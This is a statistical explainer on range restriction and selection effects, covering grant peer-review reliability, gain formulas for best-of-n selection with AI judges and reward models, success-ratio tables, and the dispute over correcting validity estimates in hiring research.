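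The correlation between fresh readings of the selected answers also has a lower limit. As selection on a single reading gets stricter, this correlation approaches ρ/(1 + ρ), where ρ is the reliability in the pool. For a judge with a reliability of .90, the limit is .47. If fresh readings of the top answers barely correlate, range restriction from one noisy reading cannot be the whole explanation.

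### A dispute over grant reviewers

A similar problem arose in research funding. In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018) imitated the review process of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research. They had 43 scientists review 25 applications the NIH had already funded, and found no agreement between reviewers of the same application. They concluded that the outcome seemed to depend more on the reviewer than on the research.

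The researchers' university reported the result under the headline *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great* (Hamilton, 2018). Pier said the team was not suggesting that peer review was flawed (University of Wisconsin–Madison, *No Agreement Among Reviewers of Grant Applications*), but the team proposed weeding out the weaker applications and choosing among the rest by lottery.

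In *When zero may not be zero*, Erosheva, Martinková and Lee (2021) object to others citing the study as evidence that peer review is completely arbitrary. Funded applications come from roughly the top 18%, so they differ less in quality than applications in general. If an analyst removes most of the real differences in quality, reliability will approach zero however careful the reviewers are.

Erosheva and colleagues tested this on two sets of reviews that covered the full range of applications. One had 2,076 applications to the NIH, and the other had 72 that the American Institute of Biological Sciences reviewed. The correlation between two reviewers of the same application was .34 in the NIH set and .37 in the other, and the reliability of an average of three reviews was .61 and .64. They then recalculated these figures for only the best-rated applications. When they kept less than about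 70% of either set, the estimated reliability was zero.

They also found that when each application has only two or three reviews, the usual methods can estimate agreement between reviewers as exactly zero even if they agree slightly. These methods compare how much average scores differ between applications with how much reviews of the same application differ. If the averages happen to differ too little, the calculated variance between applications would be negative, which is impossible for a variance, so the estimate is set to zero.

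Their demonstration is less conclusive than it looks, because they ranked the applications by the same reviews they then used to measure agreement. Under the normal model, with three reviews per application and a correlation of .34 between reviewers, the estimated correlation reaches zero once the analyst keeps less than about 55% of the applications. Yet if new reviewers scored the top half, the model predicts that their ratings would still correlate at about .24. Much of the drop to zero therefore comes from reusing the reviews.

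Pier and colleagues used fresh reviewers, so this part of the explanation does not apply to their study. When applications are selected on the average of three reviews, the predicted correlation between fresh reviewers' scores is .21 for the top 18% of applications, and no less than .17 however strict the selection. Both values are above the study's 95% interval, which ran from 0 to .14. The prediction would fall to .10, inside the interval, if the NIH's original choices had tracked quality perfectly. NIH panels discuss applications after the first reviews, so their choices may be more accurate than a simple average, but perfect accuracy is implausible. Range restriction explains much of the low agreement, but probably not all of it.

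*How many reviewers are required to obtain reliable evaluations of NIH R01 grant proposals?* (Forscher, Cox and colleagues, 2019) provides stronger evidence that something else was involved. In this study, 412 scientists reviewed 48 proposals. The NIH eventually funded all 48, but the scientists saw half of them in the original versions that it had rejected, so quality probably varied more than in Pier and colleagues' sample. Each proposal had about 26 reviews, which largely avoids the problem of having too few. Even so, the average of three reviews had a reliability of only about .2, and reaching .5 would have taken 12 reviewers.

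A three-review reliability of .2 implies a correlation of about .08 between single reviewers. For range restriction alone to reduce that correlation from .34 to .08, true quality would have to vary only 40% as much among these proposals as among NIH applications in general. That is about as little as it would vary among the top 10% of applications chosen by a perfect judge, which seems too little for a sample in which half the proposals were initially rejected.

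The reviewing conditions may explain some of the remaining difference. Forscher and colleagues' reviewers worked outside a real panel, scored only three proposals each and saw invented applicant names. Their ratings of the investigator were the most reliable, and Forscher and colleagues suggest that investigators may be easier to judge because they have a record of past grants and publications. Real names might have increased agreement without making the reviewers better at judging the research.

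Other evidence also depends on how researchers measure agreement. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* reports that pairs of reviewers agreed on whether an application deserved funding for 81% to 82% of the poorer applications but only 33% to 35% of the top-scoring ones. Yet their scores differed more on the poorer applications. Two reviewers can score a poor application very differently and still both reject it, while near the cutoff a small difference in scores can lead them to opposite decisions.

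The dispute matters for AI evaluation when reviewers' ratings serve as the criterion. *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (2026) notes that low agreement between reviewers limits how well a language model can agree with them. In the standard model of random errors, the highest possible correlation with a single reviewer is the square root of the reviewers' reliability. A reliability of .34 gives a limit of .58, and the .21 predicted for the top 18% gives a limit of .46. A language model's low correlation with reviewers on the best proposals may therefore reflect the reviewers' errors as well as its own.

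Erosheva and colleagues suggest reporting the size of reviewers' errors on the rating scale instead of a reliability coefficient. A developer can do the same for a judge. If the judge's reliability is .90 and scores in the pool have a standard deviation of 1, the noise in one reading has a standard deviation of .32. That is small compared with the spread of the whole pool, but scores within the top 1% have a standard deviation of only .31, so a single reading is a poor way to rank those answers.

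## Working out what selection still gains

Selection can work well even when scores correlate only weakly with quality among the answers it keeps. In the ten-answer example, the correlation was .28 among the five top-scoring answers, yet their average quality was 1.3 points above the pool's. Choosing the five best answers would have gained 2.5 points, so selecting by score recovered 52% of the possible gain. The army's pilot stanine was also worth using, although its correlation with success was .18 among the men who would have qualified.

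### The gain formula

The gain follows from the same straight line as the formula for direct restriction, quality = r × score + error. If the line is correct, the errors average zero at every score, so they also average zero among any answers chosen by score alone. That leaves:

gain = r × average standardized score of the selected

Brogden (1949), in *A New Coefficient*, derived this result for employment tests. It needs fewer assumptions than the formula for the correlation, because the errors may be larger at some scores than at others as long as they still average zero. A developer who already has the scores can put their actual average into the formula. To plan ahead, the developer can assume that scores are normally distributed and use the average highest score of n draws:

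| Answers drawn | Winner's average score | Gain, r = .30 | Gain, r = .50 | Gain, r = .70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.31 | 0.51 | 0.72 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.46 | 0.77 | 1.08 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.75 | 1.25 | 1.76 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.97 | 1.62 | 2.27 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 1.16 | 1.93 | 2.70 |

For the judge with a validity of .50, going from 10 answers to 100 adds 0.48 standard deviations of quality, going from 100 to 1,000 adds 0.37, and going from 1,000 to 10,000 adds 0.31. The total gain keeps rising, but each step requires ten times as many answers as the last.

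The gain keeps rising because range restriction doesn't change the slope of quality on score. Among the top 1% of answers, the correlation is only .18, but an answer that scores one point higher is still half a point better on average. Tightening selection from the top 1% to the top 0.1% therefore raises average quality from 1.33 to 1.68 standard deviations above the pool's average.

The gain from best-of-n is measured in standard deviations of quality among answers to the same prompt, and that standard deviation may be small. In Landesberg's main experiment, only 19% of the variance in the reference labels was within prompts, so one within-prompt standard deviation was 0.44 of an overall one. A gain of 1.25 within-prompt standard deviations on those labels would be only 0.55 overall standard deviations. Multiplying the gain by the within-prompt standard deviation of the raters' scores gives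 the expected improvement in rating points.

Any error in r produces a proportional error in the predicted gain. If an audit finds a within-prompt correlation of .50 ± .10, the predicted gain from best-of-100 ranges from 1.00 to 1.50. Employers face more uncertainty. Structured interviews have an average validity of .42, but Sackett and colleagues estimate that it falls to .18 or lower in about a tenth of settings. An employer who hires the top 10% of applicants would gain 0.74 standard deviations of job performance at the average validity, but only 0.32 at .18.

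### How often chance would do better

The formula gives an average, and individual choices vary widely around it. When r is .50, the answer chosen by best-of-4 is worse than another answer drawn at random about 35% of the time, and for best-of-100 this falls to about 17%. A user who sees one disappointing answer has therefore learned little about whether selection works.

The average result of several choices is much steadier than the result of one. Beaton and Barone (1981), in *The Usefulness of Selection Tests in College Admissions*, gave a formula for how often a random selection would match or beat one based on a test. They concluded that random selection seldom does better, even when the test's correlation with the outcome is fairly small. If a college admits 10 of 100 applicants using a test with a validity of .30, the expected gain is 0.52 standard deviations, and a random choice of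 10 would do at least that well only about 4% of the time. With 100 places and 1,000 applicants, the chance is negligible.

### Why the winner is worse than its score

The gain formula also implies that the selected answers are less exceptional than their scores. With r at .50, the winner of best-of-100 scores 2.51 standard deviations above average, but its quality is only 1.25 above. This is regression to the mean. The highest-scoring answer usually reaches the top both because it is good and because the judge overrates it.

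Suppose the judge's scores for a prompt average 70 with a standard deviation of 8, expert ratings have the same average and spread, and the two correlate at r = .50. The answer the judge scores highest out of 100 will get about 90 from the judge but about 80 from the experts. The judge gives answers that the experts rate 80 an average score of only 75, because its scores also regress towards the average, so the other 15 points are error in the winner's favour. In general, a share r² of the winner's lead over the average comes from its quality and the rest from error, so here quality accounts for only a quarter of the 20-point lead.

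Scoring the winner again reveals little of this error if the judge is consistent. With a reliability of .90, a fresh score for the winner will average about 88 instead of 90, because the random noise that helped the answer win does not carry over. The remaining 13 points of error come from features that the judge consistently rewards and the experts do not, such as length or a confident tone.

A developer who reports winners' scores as evidence of progress will therefore overstate it. Moving from best-of-4 to best-of-100 raises the average winning score by 1.48 standard deviations, but quality by only 0.74. To compare fairly, the developer needs to rate the winners on the criterion, or at least predict the gain in quality by multiplying the rise in scores by r.

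### Checking recovery against the within-prompt correlation

Gain depends on how strict the selection is, so it is a poor way to compare evaluators used at different values of n. Brogden proposed comparing them by recovery instead, which he called selective efficiency.

This ratio requires only three averages. In Brogden's worked example, a test places 12 of 51 people in its upper category. The criterion averages 4.0 for all 51 people, 4.9 for those 12, and 6.0 for the 12 who score highest on it. Selecting by the test therefore gains 0.9 of a possible 2.0 points, or 45%.

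Recovery equals r, however strict the selection, if the criterion rises in a straight line with the score and the two have distributions of the same shape. The straight line makes the evaluator's gain equal to r times the average standardized score of the selected candidates. The matching shapes make the gain from choosing the best candidates on the criterion equal to that average score. Dividing the first gain by the second leaves r. In the ten-answer example, where both distributions are the whole numbers from 1 to 10, recovery for the top five was 52% and r was .50.

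Brogden adds that the criterion's units must mean the same thing throughout the scale. Counts of errors or finished products meet this condition, but ratings may not. If experts see a larger difference between a 4 and a 5 than between a 2 and a 3, an average rating does not quite measure average quality. Brogden thought it would probably be impossible to determine how serious this problem is for a given rating scale.

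Landesberg derives the same equality for best-of-n with normally distributed scores. For a judge with a within-prompt correlation of .50, recovery should therefore be 50%, whether the developer draws 4 answers or 1,000. Landesberg's test of five judges on a shared sample of 500 prompts, with four answers each, allows a check:

| Judge | Within-prompt r | Recovery | Difference from r |
|---|---|---|---|
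| GPT-5.2 | .70 | 69% | −1 point |
| GPT-4.1-mini | .47 | 44% | −3 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | .42 | 48% | +6 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | .27 | 24% | −3 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | .23 | 19% | −4 points |

The prediction is off by about 3.5 points on average. The largest miss is within the margin of error that Landesberg found for recovery when about 490 prompts were labeled. The reference labels may be scores from GPT-5, in which case GPT-5.2's high figures partly reflect its similarity to an earlier OpenAI model. That would not invalidate the check, because r and recovery use the same labels.

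Recovery differs more from r in some of Landesberg's other tests. The main GPT-5 judge had a within-prompt correlation of .27 but a recovery of 21%. Landesberg attributes the gap to tied scores, unusual extreme values and errors whose size depends on quality. Ties can reduce recovery by lowering the winner's standardized score. If a judge scores four answers 90, 90, 90 and 60, the winner is only about half a standard deviation above the prompt's average, compared with 1.03 for the best of four normally distributed scores. Using the winners' actual scores in the gain formula corrects for this.

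Recovery can also be well above r. On 300 prompts from RewardBench 2, a public test for reward models, recovery was 87% and the within-prompt correlation was .63. This can happen when answers are either right or wrong. Suppose a judge scores the one right answer 90 and three wrong answers 80, 20 and 10. The judge picks the right answer, so recovery is 100%. But the correlation is .65, because the judge gave three equally wrong answers very different scores.

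Landesberg gives rough targets for best-of-4: a within-prompt correlation of .17 to recover 25%, .42 to recover 50% and .76 to recover 75%. The lowest target looks too optimistic, since the main judge had a correlation of .27 and still recovered less than 25%. Assuming that recovery equals the correlation is simpler and comes closer for that judge, but measuring recovery directly is better whenever the developer has enough labels.

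### How many of the selected are good

An average gain is less useful when an answer either works or fails, as with a mathematical proof or a piece of code, because the developer wants to know what share of the selected answers work. Taylor and Russell, two industrial psychologists, published tables for the equivalent hiring problem in 1939. An employer uses the base rate (the share of employees who would be satisfactory without the test), the selection ratio and r to look up the success ratio (the share of those selected who will be satisfactory).

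O'Reilly's *Appendix A. The Taylor-Russell Tables* reprints them. If 5% of employees are satisfactory, for example, hiring the top 5% on a test with a validity of .15 raises the share to 9%. The tables assume that scores and performance follow a joint normal distribution and that anyone above a certain level of performance is satisfactory. Their smallest selection ratio is 5%, but the same calculation works for stricter selection. For a judge with a validity of .50, it gives these success ratios:

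| Share of the pool that is good | Keep the top 10% | Keep the top 1% | Keep the top 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 84% | 94% | 97% |
| 10% | 32% | 52% | 68% |
| 1% | 5% | 13% | 23% |

When the developer keeps the top 1% of answers, about half of those kept are good if 10% of the pool is good, but only 13% are if 1% of the pool is good. In both cases the judge is the same and the selected answers average 1.33 standard deviations above the pool's mean. The results differ because an answer must be 1.28 standard deviations above the mean to count as good in the first case, and 2.33 in the second.

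Selection helps more in relative terms when good answers are rare. It multiplies the share of good answers by 13 when the base rate is 1%, and by about five when it is 10%. But at a base rate of 1%, most of the selected answers are still bad, so someone has to check them before use. To make half of the top 1% good at that base rate, the judge would need a validity of about .88.

### The Erdős problems

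Mathematics provides a real case with a very low base rate. In *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) used Google's Gemini to attempt 700 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős that a public database listed as open. An AI verifier checked proofs in ordinary language and passed answers to 212 problems. Human experts then set aside 12 of those answers as ambiguous, which left 200 to grade.

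| Result | Answers | Share of the 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed | 137 | 68.5% |
| Technically correct | 63 | 31.5% |
| Correct on the problem as intended | 13 | 6.5% |

The success ratio depends heavily on the criterion. Fifty of the 63 technically correct answers solved a different problem from the one intended, for instance because the database's wording allowed an easier reading. An evaluator that checks only whether a proof is valid cannot catch this. Of the remaining 13 problems, eight already had solutions in the published literature. Feng and colleagues classify the other five as seemingly new solutions that the AI found on its own. If the developer wanted new results, the success ratio was 2.5%.

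The low success ratio of 6.5% is weak evidence about how well the verifier ranked the answers, because the experts graded only answers that had passed, which leaves the base rate unknown. If the verifier missed no good answers, the base rate would be 13 in 700, or 1.9%. An evaluator that ranked every answer perfectly and passed 212 of them would then have a success ratio of only 6%, because there would be only 13 good answers to find. An evaluator with a validity of .50 would reach about 5%.

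When the cutoff is this lenient, the success ratio is barely higher for a perfect evaluator than for a mediocre one. The 137 flawed answers show that the verifier passed far too many, partly because of where the cutoff was set. It still reduced the experts' work from as many as 700 answers to 212. Feng and colleagues would have needed to grade a random sample of the rejected answers to find out how many were good.

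The study dates from January 2026, and its success ratio does not describe current systems. According to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), OpenAI released results that August from a model called Astra on ten open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. All ten came with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. This check rejects flawed proofs even when correct ones are rare, so a low base rate no longer fills the selected group with errors. People still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the intended problem and that the result is new.

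### Whether higher scores keep predicting higher quality

The gain formula assumes that quality rises in a straight line with the score across the whole range. Suppose instead that quality rises this way only up to two standard deviations above the average score, then stays flat. For a judge with a validity of about .50, the gain would level off at about 1.0 standard deviations, compared with the 1.62 that the formula predicts for best-of-1,000.

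Psychologists have debated whether this happens with tests of ability. In the "good-enough" view, ability above a certain threshold does not improve performance further. Coward and Sackett (1990) found straight-line relationships between ability and job performance, but Arneson, Sackett and Beatty (2011) point out in *Ability-Performance Relationships in Education and Employment Settings* that earlier studies were not sensitive enough to detect a change at the very top. They examined four large data sets from education and employment. In all four, performance rose with ability throughout the range, and the relationship was commonly stronger at the top than at the bottom. Where it is stronger at the top, a straight line would slightly understate the gain from strict selection.

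Evidence from highly selective colleges supports the same conclusion. Friedman, Sacerdote and colleagues (2025), in *Standardized Test Scores and Academic Performance at Ivy-Plus Colleges*, compared students' SAT and ACT scores with their first-year grades. They sorted the students with scores into 17 groups and found a straight-line relationship that continued up to perfect scores. Students with a perfect score had first-year grade averages about 0.4 to 0.5 points higher on a 4-point scale than students with an SAT score of 1200, a difference of roughly one standard deviation.

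The colleges had already selected these students, partly on other evidence, which could distort the slope. Students admitted with low scores probably had other strengths. Friedman and colleagues note that if those strengths also led to better grades, the study would understate how much test scores matter. In the same data, high-school grades were much more weakly related to performance. A fall from a perfect 4.0 to 3.2 predicted a drop of less than 0.1 points in first-year grades, so a measure that admissions officers rely on can still be poor at distinguishing among the students they admit.

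Wai and Brown (2021), in *Developmental Histories Facilitating the Emergence of Creative Scientific Expertise*, review the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, which has followed young people in the top 1% of ability into adulthood. Higher early scores were associated with more patents and publications and a higher rate of university tenure, and some studies found linear relationships even within these high-ability groups.

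Comparisons between gifted people and everyone else are weaker evidence on this point. *Improving Gifted Talent Development Can Help Solve Multiple Consequential Real-World Problems* reports that gifted students earn doctorates, patents and similar distinctions at two to eight times the general rate. Supporters of a threshold also expect gifted people to outperform average ones, so testing whether the relationship flattens requires comparisons among the gifted.

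The threshold view is most popular in research on creativity, where some psychologists argue that very high ability adds nothing or even gets in the way. Wai and Brown find little consistent support for this. Several studies that reported a threshold had small samples, and the reported thresholds fell at different levels of ability. Most larger studies found none. Defenders also point out that many gifted children never become eminent, but a linear relationship with a modest correlation predicts this too, because achievement still varies widely among people with the same score.

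Some outcomes do have a curved relationship with ability. *Understanding the functional form of the relationship between childhood cognitive ability* compared ability in childhood with finances in adulthood. Debt was highest among people of average ability and lower at both ends. For measures of wealth, a straight line described most people, with departures mainly at the extremes. Although these departures involve few people, they matter for strict selection because it takes all its candidates from one extreme.

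If quality rises more slowly among the highest scores, stricter selection still improves it, but by less than the formula predicts. Zhou, Kuncel and Sackett (2024), in *Examining the Existence of Cognitive Thresholds in Highly Quantitative College Courses*, similarly distinguish a relationship that always rises from one that rises at a constant rate.

Their own data suggest that the relationship between scores and grades bends at the bottom of the range. Of 628 mathematics majors, only two both scored below 600 on SAT mathematics and averaged above 3.5 in their major. Differences like this among weak candidates can account for much of the correlation across a whole pool. When they do, r overstates how much a higher score is worth at the top. A language-model judge that is good at spotting terrible answers could have the same problem.

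Studies of people support the straight line for well-designed ability tests, but AI evaluators make different kinds of errors, and with some of these errors the gain levels off or reverses. Even for people, there is little data beyond the top 1% of ability, which corresponds roughly to best-of-100, so a developer who uses best-of-1,000 is relying on a part of the curve that has not been well studied.

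## Correcting a validity figure measured only on selected outputs

Developers often ask people to rate only the answers that users saw or that a filter kept, and then want to know how well their judge works in general. Range restriction usually makes the correlation between the judge's scores and human ratings lower among these answers than in the full pool. Developers can estimate the full-pool correlation by applying the earlier formula in reverse, but they need to know which score was used for selection and how much its range narrowed.

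### When the judge's own score made the selection

Best-of-n chooses by one score and nothing else, so its restriction is direct. The correction is:

pool validity = rU / √(1 − r² + r²U²)

Here r is the correlation among the selected answers, and U is the standard deviation of scores in the pool divided by the standard deviation of scores among the selected answers. The developer needs quality labels only for the selected answers, but needs the judge's scores for every answer in the pool. A developer who has discarded the unselected answers can often sample the same model again on the same prompts and score the new answers.

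Suppose a developer generates a large number of answers to each prompt and keeps the 1% that the judge scores highest. People rate those answers, and their ratings correlate .18 with the judge's scores. For the top 1%, U is 3.21, so the numerator is .18 × 3.21, or .58. The denominator is 1.14, which gives a corrected validity of .51. This is the same judge as before, with a validity of .50, and the difference is due to rounding.

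The formula applies only to the scores used to make the selection. If the judge scores the selected answers again, selection has restricted the new scores only indirectly. For a judge with a reliability of .90 and a validity of .50, new scores for the top 1% of answers would correlate .21 with quality, and putting their own U of 1.93 into the formula would give a validity of only .38 instead of .50.

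When only the winning answer to each prompt has a quality label, the developer can subtract the prompt's average score from the winner's score but cannot subtract its average quality. Differences in quality between prompts then act as noise. In Landesberg's main data, these differences made up 81% of the variance in quality. With that share, a correlation of .24 among the winners of best-of-100 would shrink to about .10, and the correction for range restriction would not reverse the loss. To remove this noise, the developer needs labels for at least two answers to each prompt.

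Developers who also want to correct for noise in the ratings should do so before correcting for selection. Raters agree less on the selected answers than they would on the whole pool, so that level of agreement applies only to the validity figure measured on the same answers. If the ratings of the selected answers have a reliability of .60, correcting for noise first gives .61 in the example, whereas correcting for selection first gives .65, which is too high.

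### How uncertain the corrected figure is

The correction magnifies chance errors along with the correlation. With 100 labels, the 95% interval around a correlation of .18 runs from −.02 to .36. Correcting both ends widens it to −.05 to .78, so the judge could be anywhere from useless to excellent. Brown, Oswald and Converse describe the same trade-off in personnel selection, where a corrected correlation is less biased but has a larger standard error.

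The table shows how many labels a developer needs if the judge's true validity in the pool is .50. The third column gives the number needed for an 80% chance of distinguishing the correlation from zero.

| Answers labelled | Correlation among them | Labels to detect it | Labels to estimate pool validity within about ±.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample | .50 | 30 | 220 |
| Top half | .33 | 70 | 500 |
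| Top 10% | .23 | 145 | 1,000 |
| Top 1% | .18 | 240 | 1,700 |

These counts treat every label as independent, so within-prompt correlations need more.

For this purpose, one label on a randomly chosen answer is about as informative as eight labels on answers from the top 1%. Thirty random labels would give an interval of roughly .17 to .73, narrower than the interval from 100 labels at the top. A team about to pay for more ratings of its best outputs would usually learn more about its judge from a small random sample.

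### Treating the discarded answers as missing data

The judge has already scored the discarded answers, so they lack only a quality rating. General statistical methods for incomplete data work here if the recorded scores account for which answers were rated.

The simplest method starts from the regression line of quality on score. As Oh, Mendoza and Le (2023), in *To correct or not to correct for range restriction*, point out, direct selection leaves the slope of this line unchanged. The developer can therefore:

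1. fit the line to the labelled answers and measure how widely their quality varies around it
2. use the line to predict quality for every answer in the pool
3. add the variance of the predictions to the variance around the line, to get the total variance of quality
4. take the square root of the predictions' share of that total, with the sign of the slope

This method is equivalent to the correction formula when the only labels come from directly selected answers, but it can also combine labels from different parts of the pool. Suppose the developer with 100 labels from the top 1% adds 30 from a random sample. The two groups are far apart in score, so the developer can learn a lot about the slope by comparing their average quality. The margin of error for the pool's validity falls to about ±.10, roughly the same as with 220 random labels alone. The same people should rate both groups, or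 a difference between raters would look like a difference in quality.

This precision depends on quality rising in a straight line with score between the middle of the pool and the top. The developer can check whether it does by spreading some of the new labels across the scores in between.

A developer who only wants to predict the gain from stricter selection does not need the correction, because the gain formula uses only the slope and the scores. The slope estimate is still uncertain. With 100 labels from the top 1% and a true slope of .50, its interval would run from about −.05 to 1.05.

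Inverse propensity weighting, the method in the title of Bakhos and colleagues' paper on employee assessments, weights each labelled answer by the inverse of its probability of being labelled. It doesn't assume a linear relationship between scores and labels. If a developer labels every answer in the top 10% and a random one in 20 of the rest, each labelled answer from the rest counts 20 times. The method fails when some answers had no chance of being labelled, as with a strict cutoff. If only the top 1% are labelled, no weighting can make them represent answers unlike any of them. Developers can keep the method usable by routinely labelling a small random share of rejected answers.

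### When a different score made the selection

Developers often want to test a new judge on answers that an older reward model chose. Selection on the reward model's score restricts the new judge's scores indirectly, and also restricts quality. Thorndike's formula for selection on a third variable handles this. With J for the judge's score, Q for quality and F for the score that did the filtering, it is:

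pool validity = [r_JQ + r_JF × r_QF × (U² − 1)] / √{[1 + r_JF² × (U² − 1)] × [1 + r_QF² × (U² − 1)]}

All three correlations are measured on the selected answers, and U refers to the filtering score. Le and Schmidt (2006), in *Correcting for Indirect Range Restriction in Meta-Analysis*, explain that psychologists can rarely use this formula because employers choose people partly on recommendation letters, impressions and other things nobody scored. Applicants also decide for themselves whether to apply. An AI developer, by contrast, usually has the filtering score in a log.

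In an invented example, a reward model and a new judge each correlate .50 with quality across the full pool of answers, and .50 with each other. People label only the 10% of answers that the reward model scores highest. Among those answers, the new judge correlates .37 with quality and the reward model only .23. Dunbar and Linn's two hiring tests showed a similarly misleading gap.

Hunter, Schmidt and Le (2006), in *Implications of direct and indirect range restriction for meta-analysis methods and findings*, offer another method for cases where the filtering score is unknown. It needs the new judge's reliability and the standard deviation of its scores in both the pool and the selected group. Selection on some other score can act only on the stable part of the judge's scores, because the random noise in them comes later. The stable part has therefore narrowed more than the scores have. With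 a reliability of .90, the method works like this in the example:

1. The standard deviation of the judge's scores among the selected is .890 of its value in the pool. Removing the noise from both gives .877 for the stable part.
2. The judge's reliability among the selected is .874. Dividing .369 by its square root gives .395, the correlation between the stable part and quality.
3. The formula for direct restriction, with a U of 1/.877, raises this to .44.
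4. The judge's actual scores contain noise, so multiplying by the square root of .90 gives their validity, .42.

The answer is still too low, because the method assumes that the filtering score reveals nothing about quality beyond what the stable part of the judge's scores already reveals. Here the reward model and the judge each detect some things that the other misses. *Revisiting Case IV*, named after psychologists' label for the method, *Revisiting Case IV* calls this assumption untestable and argues that it may be hard to meet. Le and Schmidt compared the method with the direct formula across 648 combinations of conditions, some of which broke the assumption badly. They found it relatively more accurate even then, though in this example the advantage is slight:

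| Method | Estimated validity of the new judge (true value .50) |
|---|---|
| No correction | .37 |
| Direct formula, with the judge's own U of 1.12 | .41 |
| Hunter, Schmidt and Le | .42 |
| Thorndike's formula for a third variable | .50 |
| Direct formula, with the reward model's U of 2.43 | .69 |

The last row shows the most dangerous error. A developer who knows only that the filter kept 10% of answers might look up the U for a 10% selection ratio and apply it to the new judge, even though that judge did none of the selecting.

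### How hiring research overcorrected

Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) argue in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* that psychologists made much the same mistake for decades. They examined meta-analyses, each combining many studies of one kind of hiring test. In some of these studies, applicants take the test and employers may use the scores to decide whom to hire, which can produce a large U. In others, the people tested already have the job. In most of the meta-analyses for which the paper reports the share of these employee studies, that share was three-quarters or more.

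An employee study has no scores from rejected applicants, so it cannot supply a U. Researchers took the average U from the applicant studies and applied it to every study. But the employees had won their jobs on some other basis, so selection had restricted their scores on the new test only indirectly. The formula for this is:

u² on the new test = 1 − r² × (1 − u² on the hiring method)

Here r is the correlation between the new test and the hiring method among all applicants. If the employer hired the top half and r is .50, the standard deviation on the new test falls only to .92 of its original value, so U is 1.09. If the employer had hired the top half on the new test itself, U would be about 1.67. Sackett and colleagues found no correlation much above .50 between different kinds of hiring methods, so they expect indirect restriction to change U by less than 10% in most employee studies.

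A European meta-analysis of ability tests, for example, took an average U of 1.61 from 20 of its 120 studies and applied it to all of them, although 78% of the studies tested current employees. Correcting for noise in the performance ratings raised the average validity from .29 to .40, and then correcting for range restriction raised it to .62.

For just over half of the studies behind that U of 1.61, the researchers inferred U from the share of applicants hired instead of comparing standard deviations. This inference assumes that the employer considered only the test. Sackett and colleagues tested this kind of inference with data from 174 colleges and universities, which offered places to an average of 62% of applicants. If SAT scores alone had decided the offers, U would have been 1.54. Because the colleges also considered other evidence, the U measured from the scores of applicants and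 enrolled students averaged 1.2. An observed correlation of .30 would be corrected to .44 with the inferred U and .35 with the measured one.

Other researchers had assumed a U without data. In one meta-analysis of interviews, the applicant studies had an average U of 1.63, which corresponds to hiring about half of applicants. For the employee studies, the researchers assumed that employers had hired only 5% of applicants. Sackett and colleagues saw no reason why employers would be ten times as selective in the studies that lacked information.

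They then recalculated the field's standard estimates, which came from a 1998 summary by Frank Schmidt and John Hunter. Where they could not find a trustworthy U, they made no correction for range restriction. Most of the methods that had ranked high still did, but their average validities fell by .10 to .20. The estimate for ability tests dropped from .51 to .31, for unstructured interviews from .38 to .19, and for structured interviews from .51 to .42.

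The revised view of range restriction was the main reason the estimates changed for ability tests and unstructured interviews, but some other estimates fell for different reasons. The estimate for work samples, in which applicants perform part of the job, fell from .54 to .33 because a newer meta-analysis replaced an old study. The estimate for work experience fell because the new figure counts only experience from before a person was hired.

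### The argument over leaving figures uncorrected

Sackett and colleagues call their policy "conservative estimation". When they know a correction is too large and have no better one, they would rather report a figure that is slightly too low than one that may be much too high. SIOP, the professional society for industrial-organizational psychologists, summarized the advice as "when in doubt, don't correct".

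*Revisiting Sackett et al.'s (2022) Rationale Behind Their Recommendation* (Oh, Le and Roth, 2023) disputed the reasoning. Oh, Mendoza and Le cite that paper as evidence that corrections can be substantial even when u is .90 or higher, and add that u averages about .70 for ability tests and about .90 for personality tests. If so, leaving every figure uncorrected understates the validity of ability tests more than that of personality tests. Kulikowski (2023) argues in *It takes more than meta-analysis to kill cognitive ability* that employers select on ability even without an ability test, because educational requirements and interviews also reflect it.

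Sackett, Berry and colleagues (2023) replied in *Correcting for range restriction in meta-analysis* that they do endorse correction whenever the necessary information is available. They accept that range restriction is severe in some employee studies but consider such studies uncommon.

Both sides cited a 1984 meta-analysis by Schmitt and colleagues. Oh, Mendoza and Le quoted its finding that validities were about the same in employee and applicant studies, which suggests similar restriction in both. Sackett, Berry and colleagues point out in *A reply to commentaries on "Revisiting the design of selection systems"* that the quoted sentence goes on to make an exception for studies in which the employer had used the test to hire. For ability tests, the average validity was .34 in employee studies, .30 in applicant studies where the employer ignored the scores, and .26 where the employer used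 them. This pattern supports Sackett and colleagues, although differences between the jobs studied could also contribute.

The largest single source of data on ability tests also supports a smaller correction. In 1983, Hunter estimated a U of about 1.5 for the General Aptitude Test Battery, a US government test that employers in these studies had not used for hiring. A later reanalysis of the reports behind that estimate, which adjusted for differences between applicant pools and the whole workforce, gave about 1.16. A newer set of studies of the same test gives 1.06. These three values would correct an observed correlation of .30 to .43, .34 and .32 respectively.

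Validity can fall noticeably even when U is close to 1, which weakens the case for making no correction. U compares only the spread of scores on the new test before and after selection. Suppose an ability test has a validity of .36 among applicants, and an employer hires the top half using a method that has a validity of .40 and correlates .30 with the test. The test's U is only 1.03, yet its validity among those hired falls to .31. Selection has also reduced the variation in performance and the covariance between performance and the test. Sackett and colleagues calculated that plausible indirect restriction would raise their estimate for ability tests from .31 to no more than .34, but they used the Hunter, Schmidt and Le method, which assumes this additional effect is absent.

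The old estimates were therefore probably much too high, and some of the new ones are probably a little too low. In *The need for "Considered Estimation" versus "Conservative Estimation"*, Bobko, Roth and colleagues (2025) also object that uncorrected figures are a poor basis for ranking. If selection has restricted the range of scores more on one test than on another, their uncorrected validities may differ even when the tests are equally valid. A ranking of AI judges has the same problem when each judge was validated on a different product's filtered outputs.

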